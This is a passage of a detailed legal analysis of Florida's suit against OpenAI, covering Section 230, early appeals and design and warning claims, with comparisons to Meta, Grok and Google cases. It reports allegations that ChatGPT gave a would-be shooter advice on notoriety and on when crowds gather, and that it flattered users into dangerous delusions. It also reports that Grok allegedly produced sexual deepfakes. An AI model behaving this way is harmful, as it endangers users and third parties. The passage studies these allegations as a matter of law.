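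The remand Uthmeier won made *Doe* more important. The Highlands County judge must follow it, whereas Cannon would have had to follow the Eleventh Circuit on Section 230 and could have treated *Doe* as merely persuasive. *Doe* is about as favorable on publisher treatment as OpenAI could hope for, though OpenAI fought to keep the case out of the Highlands County court.

### When OpenAI can raise the defenses

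OpenAI can raise both defenses in a motion to dismiss, as long as the facts they depend on appear in the complaint. If that motion fails, it must plead the defenses in its answer. After the parties have exchanged evidence, it can ask for summary judgment, which ends a claim without a trial when there is no real dispute about the important facts. In 2021 Florida adopted the federal standard for summary judgment, which defendants generally find easier to meet than the old one. Any remaining claim goes to trial, where OpenAI can raise the same legal points again.

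A fuller record could help either side. OpenAI might show that a particular answer repeated a web page almost word for word, which would strengthen its Section 230 argument for that answer. The state might find internal documents showing that OpenAI deliberately trained ChatGPT to give the kind of answer at issue.

Appeals courts usually defer to a jury's view of the facts, but under *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984) judges must examine the record for themselves when those facts determine whether speech is protected. Section 230 has no comparable rule, so the First Amendment defense has an advantage after a verdict. But OpenAI would much rather appeal as soon as a judge refuses to dismiss the case, before years of expense and before the state questions its executives and reads its internal documents.

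### *California v. Meta* and early appeals

State attorneys general, school districts and local governments sued Meta over social media addiction, and Meta moved to dismiss their claims under Section 230. The federal trial judge held that the statute covered only some of the platform features at issue and let the claims over the others continue, and Meta immediately appealed.

On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held in *California v. Meta* that Meta had to wait for a final decision before appealing over Section 230. Federal appeals courts can normally review only final decisions, with an exception for certain rights that a trial would destroy. One example is the qualified immunity of government officials, which protects them from going through a lawsuit at all. Sophia Cope of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital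 rights group, explained in Deeplinks' *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) that an immunity from suit is lost once the trial happens, but an appeals court can restore an immunity from liability afterward by throwing out the judgment. The Ninth Circuit treated Section 230 as an immunity from liability.

The argument was mostly about one sentence in subsection (e)(3). Its first half says "no cause of action may be brought" under an inconsistent state law, and its second half rules out liability. Meta argued that the first half must bar the lawsuit itself, because otherwise it would add nothing to the second. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen answered that Congress was being doubly careful. The original House bill didn't include the sentence, and a congressional report described the changes that added it as "minor modifications". Nguyen thought a new immunity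 from suit would not have been minor.

Mike Masnick's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) criticizes the ruling's account of history and its likely effects. Masnick, who edits the technology site Techdirt, cites Jeff Kosseff, who wrote a history of Section 230 and says the negotiators added the sentence deliberately to prevent litigation. He also argues that Section 230 is valuable mainly because it ends cases early, before legal costs push websites into deleting lawful posts. He notes that the ruling lets more than 3,000 suits against social media companies go forward. Cope similarly warns that small services will suffer more than Meta, which can afford to defend itself.

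The critics have a good point about the text, since "no cause of action may be brought" does sound like a rule about filing lawsuits. Their argument about cost is weaker as a reading of the law. Masnick quotes an earlier opinion in which the Ninth Circuit warned that close cases should be decided in favor of immunity, or websites would die from "ten thousand duck-bites". But a rule for deciding close cases does not imply that the loser may appeal immediately. Trial judges in the Ninth Circuit can still dismiss a case under Section 230 on the first motion.

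The ruling does not bind anyone in Florida, and the exception it interpreted applies to federal appeals. Under Florida's constitution, the district courts of appeal can hear early appeals only when the Florida Supreme Court's rules allow them. Florida Rule of Appellate Procedure 9.130 lists the orders that qualify. It includes orders denying certain governmental immunities but has no entry for Section 230 or for a First Amendment defense as such.

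Even if Masnick and Kosseff are right about Section 230, OpenAI probably could not demand an early appeal. In *Johnson v. Fankell* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Idaho did not have to give officials an early appeal on qualified immunity, although federal courts would have given them one. OpenAI could ask the Sixth District for certiorari, a discretionary form of review, but it would have to show a serious legal error and harm that a later appeal could not repair. The Florida Supreme Court held in *Martin-Johnson v. Savage* (1987) that the ordinary burden of litigation is not that kind of harm.

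The state faces a similar delay if the court dismisses only some of its counts. The counts share so many facts that the state would usually have to wait until the case ends to appeal. Count IV, on children's data, is the most likely exception because it overlaps least with the others.

Rule 9.130 allows two kinds of early appeal that could matter here. Altman, who lives in California, could appeal immediately if the judge rejected an argument that Florida courts have no jurisdiction over him, but that appeal would not address either main defense. An order granting or refusing an injunction can also be appealed immediately. In April, Florida's Sixth District Court of Appeal (2026) reviewed a judge's refusal to grant an injunction without notice to the other side. If the Highlands County judge grants Uthmeier's September request for an injunction, OpenAI can appeal and argue that the state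 is unlikely to win because of Section 230 or the First Amendment. That may be OpenAI's earliest chance to put both defenses before an appeals court.

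## Section 230: who provided ChatGPT's words

OpenAI must satisfy a three-part test to use Section 230 against any of Florida's claims. It has to be a provider or user of an interactive computer service, the claim has to treat it as the publisher or speaker of information, and that information has to come from another information content provider. The Ninth Circuit stated this test in *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), and other courts use similar ones.

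ChatGPT almost certainly counts as an interactive computer service, since the statutory definition includes nearly any system that gives many users access to a server. The Florida Attorney General's complaint describes it as an online service used through a website or mobile app. Whether the suit treats OpenAI as a publisher is more contested, though *Doe v. America Online* helps OpenAI on that point. OpenAI's biggest problem is the origin of ChatGPT's answers.

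### Material contribution

Section 230 treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for developing information as a provider of it. A literal reading would remove protection from most websites, because a forum that corrects a user's spelling or crops a photograph has arguably helped develop the post. Judges have avoided this result by asking whether the service contributed to what makes the content unlawful.

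The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), in which two fair housing groups sued a site that matched people who had rooms with people who wanted them. Before using the site, subscribers had to choose answers from menus about their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and the site used the answers to decide which listings each person saw. Subscribers could also write additional comments in an empty box, and some wrote discriminatory ones.

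The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 protected the comments box but not the questions, which the company had written, or the profiles and searches it had built on the required answers. Chief Judge Alex Kozinski wrote that a site counts as a developer of unlawful material when it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality of the conduct". He gave the example of a user who writes that a named person did not steal a piece of art. A website keeps its protection if it shortens the message, but loses it if it makes the message libelous by deleting the word "not".

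In *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014), the Sixth Circuit applied the same test to a gossip site whose operator chose which submissions to post and added his own comments. The court held that the operator was not responsible for the submissions, because selecting and displaying them did not make them defamatory. Neither decision binds the Highlands County judge.

The material contribution test suits a company that handles other people's content. Roommates.com's own questions were easier to judge because the company wrote them. Much of the argument about ChatGPT is over whether its answers are more like those questions or the users' profiles. If OpenAI created the answers, a judge may not need to decide how much it contributed to their illegality.

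### The arguments for covering ChatGPT

Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, argued for protection in *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). She compared ChatGPT to a search engine, arguing that users supply the request, other people wrote the underlying material, and an algorithm predicts what text should follow. In *Authorbots* (2023), the law professor Derek Bambauer and the computer scientist Mihai Surdeanu also concluded that Section 230 would probably protect services built on ChatGPT in many cases.

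*Carafano v. Metrosplash* (2003) gives some support to the argument about prompts. Someone had made a fake profile of an actress on a dating site, partly by choosing answers from the site's questionnaire. The Ninth Circuit protected the site because a profile had no content until a user created it. ChatGPT also produces nothing until a user types something. A user who asks it to translate a libelous paragraph has supplied everything that makes the translation libelous.

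In most of the exchanges in Florida's complaint, the user's question did not contain ChatGPT's answer. Ikner, for example, allegedly asked how many people he would have to kill to become notorious. Prompting someone to speak does not ordinarily make you the source of what they say, just as a journalist is not the source of the answers in an interview.

The argument about training text relies on an analogy with search results. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man sued because a Google result showed his name next to words about indecency with a child, which came from a different case listed on the same page. The Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Google, even though Google's software had cut the excerpt in a misleading way. But every word of the excerpt already appeared on the page Google linked to, whereas a sentence ChatGPT generates has usually not appeared anywhere before.

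OpenAI could reply that ChatGPT only remixes what other people wrote. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* says this argument should fail when a plaintiff can prove that a false statement did not exist in any form before the chatbot published it. It also cites the law professor Eugene Volokh, who points out in *Large Libel Models?* that all human speech rearranges words and patterns the speaker has encountered, and that nobody excuses a person's libel for that reason. Volokh discussed the same position in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (July 2026).

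I think Volokh's answer is right about libel, but it doesn't dispose of Florida's case.

Legal scholars writing about chatbots have mostly focused on invented accusations, which have no outside source. Much of what ChatGPT allegedly told Ikner, however, was true. The facts it gave about how his handgun worked had been in manuals for years, so OpenAI can at least argue that other people provided them. The difficulty is that courts have applied Section 230, which covers "information provided by another", to messages and excerpts that someone else actually wrote.

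Supporters of coverage also call ChatGPT a neutral tool. The phrase comes from *Roommates.com*, and the law professor Eric Goldman complains that courts have never properly defined it. He argues in *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads* that no tool is really neutral, so the idea is incoherent. Working the same way for everybody cannot be what makes a tool neutral, because Roommates.com showed everyone the same menus and still lost. It is more useful to ask whether the tool adds anything to the user's input. ChatGPT plainly does, and OpenAI trained it to prefer some kinds of answer over others.

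A better argument comes from the statute itself, which defines an interactive computer service to include providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". That fairly describes some of what ChatGPT does, especially when it summarizes a web page. But the definition concerns only whether OpenAI runs an interactive computer service. A company can run one and also create content of its own, as Roommates.com did.

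### The arguments against

Justice Neil Gorsuch used the same statutory words when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google* in February 2023. He said that artificial intelligence generates poetry and polemics, which "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", and that such content is not protected. The remark doesn't reliably predict how the Court would rule, though people often quote it as a prediction. Gorsuch was testing a theory about YouTube's recommendations, he immediately added that the lawyers should assume he was right, and the Court never reached Section 230 in its decision.

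Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230 as members of the House, told the *Washington Post* in 2023 that it does not protect ChatGPT's output. Wyden said the law was about hosting and organizing users' speech, not shielding companies from the consequences of their own products. Cox reasoned from the definition that a company that helps create the content at issue is not entitled to immunity.

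Their view carries little formal weight. The Supreme Court said in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that what legislators say after a law passes is not a legitimate tool for interpreting it, and nobody in Congress was thinking about large language models in 1996. Cox's reasoning is persuasive mainly because any reader could reach it from the statute's text. The definition requires only partial responsibility for creating or developing the information, and OpenAI's model composes ChatGPT's sentences.

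The law's purpose is also in dispute. Without immunity, AI companies might make their chatbots refuse harmless questions, much as Judge Wilkinson feared in *Zeran* that services would delete harmless posts. That concern is real, but it is not quite the problem Congress set out to solve, which was that *Stratton Oakmont* discouraged moderation. OpenAI would face liability because its model produced a harmful answer, and better filtering would reduce that risk.

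### *Forrest* and *Bouck*

The most relevant rulings concern Meta's advertising tools. Andrew Forrest, an Australian billionaire, discovered in 2019 that Facebook advertisements were using his name and likeness to promote cryptocurrency and other fraudulent investments. He sued in a California state court, which dismissed his complaint in 2022, mainly under Section 230. After Forrest amended his complaint, Meta moved the case to federal court, where it was less successful.

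Forrest alleged that scammers gave Meta only basic material and that Meta's software "ultimately determines" what the finished advertisements look like. The tools could mix and match images, video, text and audio, and used generative AI to produce versions people were more likely to interact with. On June 17, 2024, Judge Pitts refused to dismiss several of his claims. Pitts acknowledged that Forrest "does not clearly allege how Meta's ad tools work". But because Section 230 is an affirmative defense, Meta had to show that the complaint left no room for dispute, and Pitts thought it left open whether the tools were neutral or contributed to the allegedly illegal parts of the advertisements.

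*Forrest* therefore decided less than its reputation suggests. Goldman thinks some judges would have required clearer allegations. He notes that Google kept its Section 230 protection in *Goddard v. Google*, about 15 years earlier, even though it had allegedly made suggestions to fraudulent advertisers.

The court needed evidence to determine what Meta's tools did to particular advertisements, and some of it was missing. On August 10, 2026, Pitts sanctioned Meta for failing to preserve data about the tools, which he called "central" to its Section 230 defense. Where Meta lacks complete delivery records for an advertisement, the court will infer that every alteration its system created for that advertisement was used. Pitts also ordered Meta to pay Forrest's legal fees and costs for the dispute. Forrest called Meta's conduct "evasive, duplicitous and deeply revealing", according to Cyber Daily.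 The sanctions may help him win the factual argument, but they do not establish that generative AI falls outside Section 230.

*Bouck v. Meta* is more informative about generated text. The plaintiffs saw advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in which well-known financial figures seemed to endorse investment groups. One showed Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America, offering stock tips. The advertisements led people who clicked into WhatsApp groups, where scammers persuaded them to buy shares in a Chinese company. The price then collapsed to 15 cents, and the plaintiffs say they lost more than $300 million.

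They blamed three of Meta's tools, according to *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026). Flexible Format chose the images, layout and placement that Meta predicted would work best. Dynamic Creative combined an advertiser's images, text and audio in new ways for different viewers. Advantage+ Creative used generative AI to write new text and alter images. The scammers allegedly used these tools to produce at least 86 versions of the advertisements featuring Subramanian.

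On March 24, 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg rejected Meta's Section 230 defense at the motion to dismiss stage. The extracts from his ruling in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) show that he relied heavily on a Reuters journalist's experiment. The journalist asked Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool for an advertisement about making 10% weekly returns. The tool produced that message and added new lines, including "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and a promise of steady weekly income from a "proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have written this without inspiration from the scammers, "but that language is still the creation of Meta".

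This directly answers the argument that the user's prompt drives the output. Seeborg also rejected the claim that the tools were neutral, because Meta had allegedly generated some of the false statements itself. On the separate question of whether Meta knew about the fraud, he was unimpressed that software rather than people had reviewed the advertisements, because Meta had chosen to use the software. A judge who took the same approach to authorship would consider it irrelevant that no OpenAI employee wrote ChatGPT's answers.

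Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests the decision can be read to mean that Section 230 can still cover text a model copies verbatim from a user or a source, but not new text. Seeborg held that the plaintiffs had alleged enough to create a factual dispute. He did not announce the rule Goldman describes or find that Meta had written any particular advertisement. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) adds that the ruling binds no other court and that the Ninth Circuit may never review it.

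Review became less likely on June 11, when Seeborg dismissed the case for a different reason. If Meta had helped write the false statements, as the plaintiffs alleged, their suit was in substance a securities class action, and a federal statute bars such actions when they are brought under state law. The order, *Bouck v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), restates the Section 230 holding without retreating from it. Because of the dismissal, the parties never tested the allegations about Meta's tools against evidence. In July another judge dismissed two similar suits on the same securities ground.

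On the same day as the March ruling, Seeborg decided a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (N.D. Cal. 2026), in Meta's favor. Financial professionals had sued over scam advertisements that impersonated them. They alleged that Meta's algorithms had amplified the advertisements, but not that Meta had helped make them. Seeborg held that Section 230 barred most of the claims, including one under FDUTPA, because the scammers had chosen the false endorsements and Meta's tools had only spread them. He allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint.

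*Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) also involved content that a user had supplied. A federal judge in California applied Section 230 to the user's claims over X's suspension of his accounts. X had decided whether to keep carrying his content, which is the kind of decision *Zeran* protected. Neither *Suddeth* nor *Ryan* helps OpenAI much with words its own model generated.

*Bouck* is the state's best precedent on this issue, but the cases differ. The new sentences in Meta's advertisements were themselves part of the fraud, while ChatGPT's answers to Ikner were harmful mostly because of what he planned to do. The closest parallel is an exchange in which Ikner asked whether he could load one type of ammunition into a different gun. ChatGPT allegedly warned him against it, then told him about a "niche" conversion product. Like Meta's tool, ChatGPT added information the user had not supplied, although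 it presumably drew that information from another source.

### The chatbot cases

No court appears to have directly decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers. Several cases that seem to have decided this addressed other issues. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, for example, is mainly a ruling on free speech and product liability.

In *Starbuck v. Google*, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued over 22 statements by Google's AI products, which had allegedly invented sexual assault accusations and a criminal record for him. A Delaware judge let the case proceed on July 24, 2026, and Claims Journal (2026) reported that the ruling could leave Google liable for the results. That is possible, but the opinion does not mention Section 230 (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). Google made three arguments from defamation law: that Starbuck had not identified who received the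 statements, had not shown that Google knew they were false or was reckless about it, and had not properly alleged damages. Google assumed for its motion that AI output can be defamatory.

Judge Adams wrote that the motion did not require a "deep dive" into the novel issues. She applied Delaware's very forgiving standard, under which a complaint survives if success is possible, even if it is improbable. She therefore accepted, for now, an allegation that Google's AI had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 people, although the only source for that number was the AI. Google may still raise Section 230 later. Leaving it out at the start is slight evidence that Google doubted the defense, since its main benefit is early dismissal, but a company can have many tactical reasons for omitting an argument.

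*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) is even easier to misread, because OpenAI won. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge gave OpenAI summary judgment on the defamation claim. According to Adams, the evidence showed that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have believed the statement, partly because of OpenAI's warnings. Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this output would probably be false. These reasons explain why the statement was not actionable as libel, but they do not show that someone other than OpenAI provided it.

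The suits over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, could produce an actual ruling on Section 230. Baldocchi, in *Defective by Design?*, describes a complaint that the political influencer Ashley St. Clair filed in New York on January 15, 2026, over sexual deepfakes. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) reports a proposed class action, filed in California on January 23, that accuses xAI of failing to build safeguards against such images. In March, three teenagers from Tennessee sued, alleging that Grok had turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, described their suit as a possible test of Section 230.

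The rulings reported so far have been procedural. In July, a New York judge refused to pause the transfer of one Grok suit to Texas (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images*, 2026). xAI has also tried to move the California class action to Texas (KQED, *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*). On July 30, a California judge let a group of women continue their suit without revealing their names (Kim, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*, 2026).

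The Grok plaintiffs may have an easier argument than Florida. A user typically uploads an ordinary photograph and asks for a sexual version. Grok adds the nudity that makes the image unlawful, so the case resembles Kozinski's example of the website that deletes the word "not". xAI would probably respond that the user requested the nudity. A ruling against xAI would help Florida on the role of prompts, but would not settle whether Section 230 applies when a chatbot repeats accurate public information.

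### One answer, taken apart

An exchange from the Florida State University case shows why that matters. Ikner allegedly asked when the student union was busiest. ChatGPT answered that "Friday evenings are notably active", especially during an event called "Friday Nights at the Union", which it said offered various activities and drew large crowds. The state's account does not identify where ChatGPT got this information, so the middle row of the table is an inference.

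| Part of the exchange | Where it probably came from |
|---|---|
| The student union as the subject, and the question of when it is busiest | Ikner's prompt |
| The name of the event, the day it takes place and the activities it offers | University web pages or event listings, through training text or a web search |
| The choice of this event as the answer, the judgment that Friday evenings are "notably active", and the wording | ChatGPT |

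If the judge asks only who created the sentence, OpenAI loses. Ikner did not write it, and the university probably didn't either. OpenAI is responsible at least "in part", which is all the definition requires.

OpenAI has a stronger argument under the material contribution test. The state objects to this answer because it could help a killer find a crowd. An event listing copied word for word might have helped him just as much, so ChatGPT's phrasing arguably contributed nothing to the harm. The state would respond that ChatGPT did more than rephrase a listing, because it connected the event to a question about crowds and gave Ikner a conclusion. But search engines also connect questions to relevant pages, and courts have protected them. This is probably OpenAI's strongest Section 230 argument in the Florida State University case.

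Other answers are much worse for the company. When Ikner asked about notoriety, ChatGPT allegedly told him that "fewer victims can still lead to national coverage" and listed circumstances that would attract it, such as an attack at an elementary school or a major college. Journalists and researchers have surely written about those factors, but ChatGPT apparently assembled them into advice for the person asking. OpenAI can hardly argue that outside sources provided what ChatGPT told Allan Brooks. It allegedly assured him that it was not role-playing and that he was "deep in the woods of something real". No website could have supplied that assurance about Brooks's own theory, because he was developing it in the conversation.

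The result may therefore vary from answer to answer. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley argued that the Section 230 analysis depends on a system's technical design. A version of ChatGPT that finds a web page and quotes it with a link has a much better defense than one that answers from its training alone. Newer versions can do both in a single reply.

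This variation makes Section 230 a poor basis for dismissing Florida's claims at the start. The state sued over ChatGPT's conduct across many conversations, not over one quotation, and at that stage the judge must accept the state's allegation that ChatGPT generates unique responses. OpenAI would have a more realistic chance at summary judgment if it has kept records that trace particular passages to their sources. Failing to keep such records hurt Meta in *Forrest*.

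## Claims about design, warnings and advertising

Section 230 is a serious defense to Florida's claims about design, warnings and advertising only if a court decides that some of ChatGPT's answers came from other people. The state would then reply that a suit over design or advertising does not treat OpenAI as the publisher of those answers. Plaintiffs have had considerable success with this argument against social media companies, even though those companies have a much stronger case than OpenAI that they carry other people's words.

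### Publisher treatment and *Lemmon v. Snap*

Publisher treatment means holding a service liable for a publisher's decisions, such as whether to post, edit or remove content. Nearly everything a website does is connected to what it publishes, so judges look at the legal duty the company allegedly broke. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!*, a woman sued Yahoo for not taking down indecent profiles of her that her former boyfriend had posted. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her negligence claim because removing profiles is a publisher's job, but it let her argue that Yahoo had broken a promise to remove them.

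The same court applied this reasoning to design in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Three young men died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car ran off the road and hit a tree after reaching 123 miles per hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them opened Snapchat's speed filter, which let users record how fast they were moving. Parents of two of the victims sued Snap for negligent design. They alleged that Snap knew many users expected the app to reward them for recording a speed above 100 miles per hour, and that it did too little about this.

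A trial judge dismissed the case against Snap under Section 230, but the Ninth Circuit reversed. It reasoned that Snap had the same duty as any manufacturer to design a reasonably safe product, and could have met that duty without altering anything its users posted. The filter's alleged danger existed even if nobody shared the resulting video.

*Lemmon* is hard to apply to ChatGPT because a speed filter can tempt someone to drive too fast whatever messages the app carries, while ChatGPT affects people almost entirely through what it tells them. In Florida's complaint, the closest parallels to the filter are the missing age checks and the memory feature that OpenAI switched on by default.

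### *Massachusetts v. Meta*

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court ruled more broadly on April 10, 2026, in *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), usually called *Massachusetts v. Meta*. The state had sued over Instagram, which allegedly had more than 300,000 daily users aged 13 to 17 in Massachusetts. It accused Meta of exploiting teenagers' vulnerability to addiction with about forty types of notification, endless scrolling, autoplaying videos and posts that vanish after 24 hours. Meta also allegedly delayed new posts when users refreshed their feeds, so that they would wait as a gambler waits for a slot machine. Other claims concerned Meta's assurances that Instagram was safe, its statements that it kept out children under 13, and public nuisance. The case therefore closely matches much of Florida's.

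Meta argued that deciding how, when and to whom to show posts is exactly what a publisher does. The court unanimously rejected this as too broad. Justice Wendlandt, who wrote the opinion, relied on the older law of libel, from which Congress took the word "publisher". On her reading, a claim treats a company as a publisher only if it would make the company liable for spreading information and that liability depends on the information's content. A libel suit meets both conditions, but the addiction claim did not, because it was "indifferent as to the content published". Instagram's features needed some content to work, but the alleged harm did not come from any particular post.

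Wendlandt did not rely on *Lemmon* because she thought Snap's filter had nothing to do with publishing, whereas Instagram's features plainly controlled how Meta published. Her approach is more useful to other plaintiffs because they would not have to show that a feature is separate from publishing. The claims about Meta's safety statements were easier to decide because Meta had made the statements itself, and Section 230 does not protect a company's own speech.

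The ruling decided only a motion to dismiss, and it did not address the First Amendment because the court declined to consider Meta's other defenses. The court heard the early appeal only because it read Section 230 as an immunity from suit, a reading the Ninth Circuit rejected in *California v. Meta*. In June, Meta asked the U.S. Supreme Court for more time to seek review.

Goldman attacks the decision in the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230*. He argues that choosing content and choosing how to present it are one decision. A newspaper editor who decides to run a story also decides whether it goes on the front page and how large its headline is. If plaintiffs can sue over presentation alone, Goldman expects them all to rewrite their complaints that way. He also complains that the court analyzed "publisher" at length but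 ignored "speaker", which the statute also uses. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which filed a brief in the case, takes the opposite view in *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Recognizes Section 230 Is No Bar*, arguing that Meta is responsible for its own design decisions.

Goldman is right about how editors work, and an infinite feed does look more like a layout decision than a speed filter. His point about "speaker" is less damaging, since treating a company as the speaker of a statement also usually means blaming it for what the statement says. But even if his main objection is right and presentation shares the protection of the content presented, OpenAI would still have to show that somebody else provided the content.

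The Highlands County judge could follow Massachusetts without contradicting *Doe v. America Online*. Wendlandt read *Zeran* as a case about harm from the content of a third party's messages, and one could read *Doe* the same way. OpenAI would answer that the Florida Supreme Court already chose the broader reading when it adopted *Zeran*'s reasoning, including its broad list of protected editorial decisions.

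### New Mexico and the Los Angeles verdict

New Mexico's case against Meta, in which the state won a $375 million jury penalty, has gone further. On August 6, 2026, a state trial judge found that Section 230 does not protect product design, algorithms or engagement features, as the law firm Crowell reported in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026). The case shows that a state attorney general can take such claims through trial, but a trial judge's ruling has little authority in other cases.

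In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive features that had harmed a young user's mental health, according to Crowell's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026). In June, Meta asked the Los Angeles judge to throw out the verdict under Section 230. It argued that the plaintiff was addicted to third-party content and not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. No ruling on that request has been reported. Because jury verdicts set no precedent, this one does not settle what Section 230 means.

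Using Meta's argument would hurt OpenAI's defense, because if teenagers are hooked on what ChatGPT tells them, OpenAI's own model generated that text.

### *Bogard*, Google Play and the duty to moderate

Crowell notes that many courts do not share the Massachusetts view. For example, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected a design claim in *Joann Bogard, et al. v. TikTok Inc., et al.* on December 15, 2025. The plaintiffs had reported videos of choking challenges, drug sales and other dangerous material to YouTube and TikTok, whose automated tools allegedly found violations in fewer than 5% of the videos. The plaintiffs sued, claiming that the tools were defective products.

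Magistrate Judge DeMarchi held that Section 230 barred the claim. The plaintiffs had framed it as a product liability claim, but the only way to fix the alleged defect was to make better decisions about which videos to remove. She contrasted *Doe 1 v. Twitter* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim that Twitter had made it too hard to report child sexual abuse material. Twitter could have made reporting easier without monitoring or deleting any posts.

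DeMarchi then distinguished the companies' policies from their factual claims. A rule such as TikTok's "We don't allow" dangerous challenges describes a policy and does not promise that the site has none. But TikTok had also said that "every report that is sent to TikTok is checked", which is either true or false. Neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment protected that statement, because TikTok could have stopped misleading people by changing the statement rather than its moderation. The plaintiffs still lost because none of them alleged that she had relied on it. Florida must prove reliance under Count IX but not under Count III.

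In late September 2026, a federal judge in California applied Section 230 to Google's advertising of its Play Store. The plaintiffs alleged that Google had promoted the store as safe while it carried fraudulent cryptocurrency apps. The judge dismissed the suit but let them amend it, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. This ruling is hard to reconcile with the Massachusetts case, where Meta's general assurances of safety counted as its own speech. The most likely explanation is that California's federal courts treat a vague promise of safety as a description of how a company screens other people's content. The Ninth Circuit did so in *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), where a dating app had called itself "designed to create a safe and secure environment".

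Plaintiffs therefore tend to lose when the company could meet their demands only by policing third-party content better, and to win when it could fix the product or correct its advertising in some other way. The *Grindr* reasoning applies poorly to ChatGPT because a statement that ChatGPT is safe is mostly about OpenAI's own software, and there is usually no third party's post to screen.

### When a design claim is really about content

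A judge can draw two tests from these rulings. The first is whether the harm comes from what the information says, as in Massachusetts. The second, used in *Lemmon* and *Bogard*, is whether the company could fix the problem without changing or removing content. The table applies both tests to the flaws the Florida Attorney General alleges.

| Alleged flaw | Does the harm come from what ChatGPT tells users? | Could OpenAI fix it without changing the answers? |
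|---|---|---|
| Memory on by default | Partly, because memory makes answers more personal | Mostly, by leaving it off until a user chooses it |
| No reliable age check | Yes, as the state worded the claim | Yes |
| Missing warnings | Sometimes | Yes, by adding a notice |
| Flattery and constant agreement | Yes | No |
| Easy access to tips on self-harm or mass murder | Yes | No |

Florida made its age-check claim harder to defend by tying the harm to content, accusing OpenAI of offering "content unsuitable for children" without verifying ages. In Massachusetts, the age-check claim survived because the state blamed Instagram's addictive features. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court distinguished a federal case in which a trafficking victim wanted identity checks to keep traffickers' messages off a platform. Florida also alleges features that promote compulsive use, and its age-check claim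 would be stronger if it connected the missing checks to those features.

Flattery is the hardest item to classify. The state can argue that it objects to ChatGPT's tendency to agree with users, whatever the subject. ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks's ideas about mathematics, and it allegedly told an accountant named Eugene Torres that he would not fall from a nineteen-story building if he "truly, wholly believed" he could fly. But the danger depends on what ChatGPT agrees with, so a judge would probably treat flattery as content. The Section 230 argument would then return to the question of who provided the words, where OpenAI's position is weakest.

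The classification matters more under the First Amendment. DeMarchi held that the design claim in *Bogard* also failed on First Amendment grounds, because the Supreme Court treated content moderation as expressive activity in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Liability for ChatGPT's flattery would likewise pressure OpenAI to change how the chatbot talks. Whether what a chatbot says is protected speech is a separate question, but an age check raises it much less directly than flattery does.

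Courts may be growing less willing to see expression in engagement features. On August 5, 2026, in *Meta v. Bonta*, Judge Davila refused to block a California law that restricts addictive feeds for minors. He thought that a feed based on a user's own habits reflected that user's interests and did not express the platform's views. The platforms have appealed. Crowell warns that companies whose AI features generate new material could lose both Section 230 and First Amendment protection. That could happen, but *Bonta* is weak support for it because a chatbot that composes new sentences does more than reflect a user's interests.

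### Warnings

*Massachusetts v. Meta* gives Florida little help on missing warnings, because Massachusetts told the court that it was not making a failure-to-warn claim. In other cases, the result has depended on which danger the warning would have covered. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the Ninth Circuit allowed a suit against the owner of a website that allegedly knew, from outside sources, about a scheme to rape its users and did not warn them. But a federal trial judge in California held in 2025 that Section 230 barred a claim that Meta should have warned users about trafficking content on its platform in general.

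Florida wants warnings that ChatGPT might make unprompted suggestions about self-harm or violence, and that it could cause addiction or cognitive decline in teenagers. The alleged dangers are those of OpenAI's own product, and the company could add a notice without changing any answer. Section 230 is therefore a weak defense, unless a court both treats the dangerous answers as other people's information and reads *Doe v. America Online* broadly.

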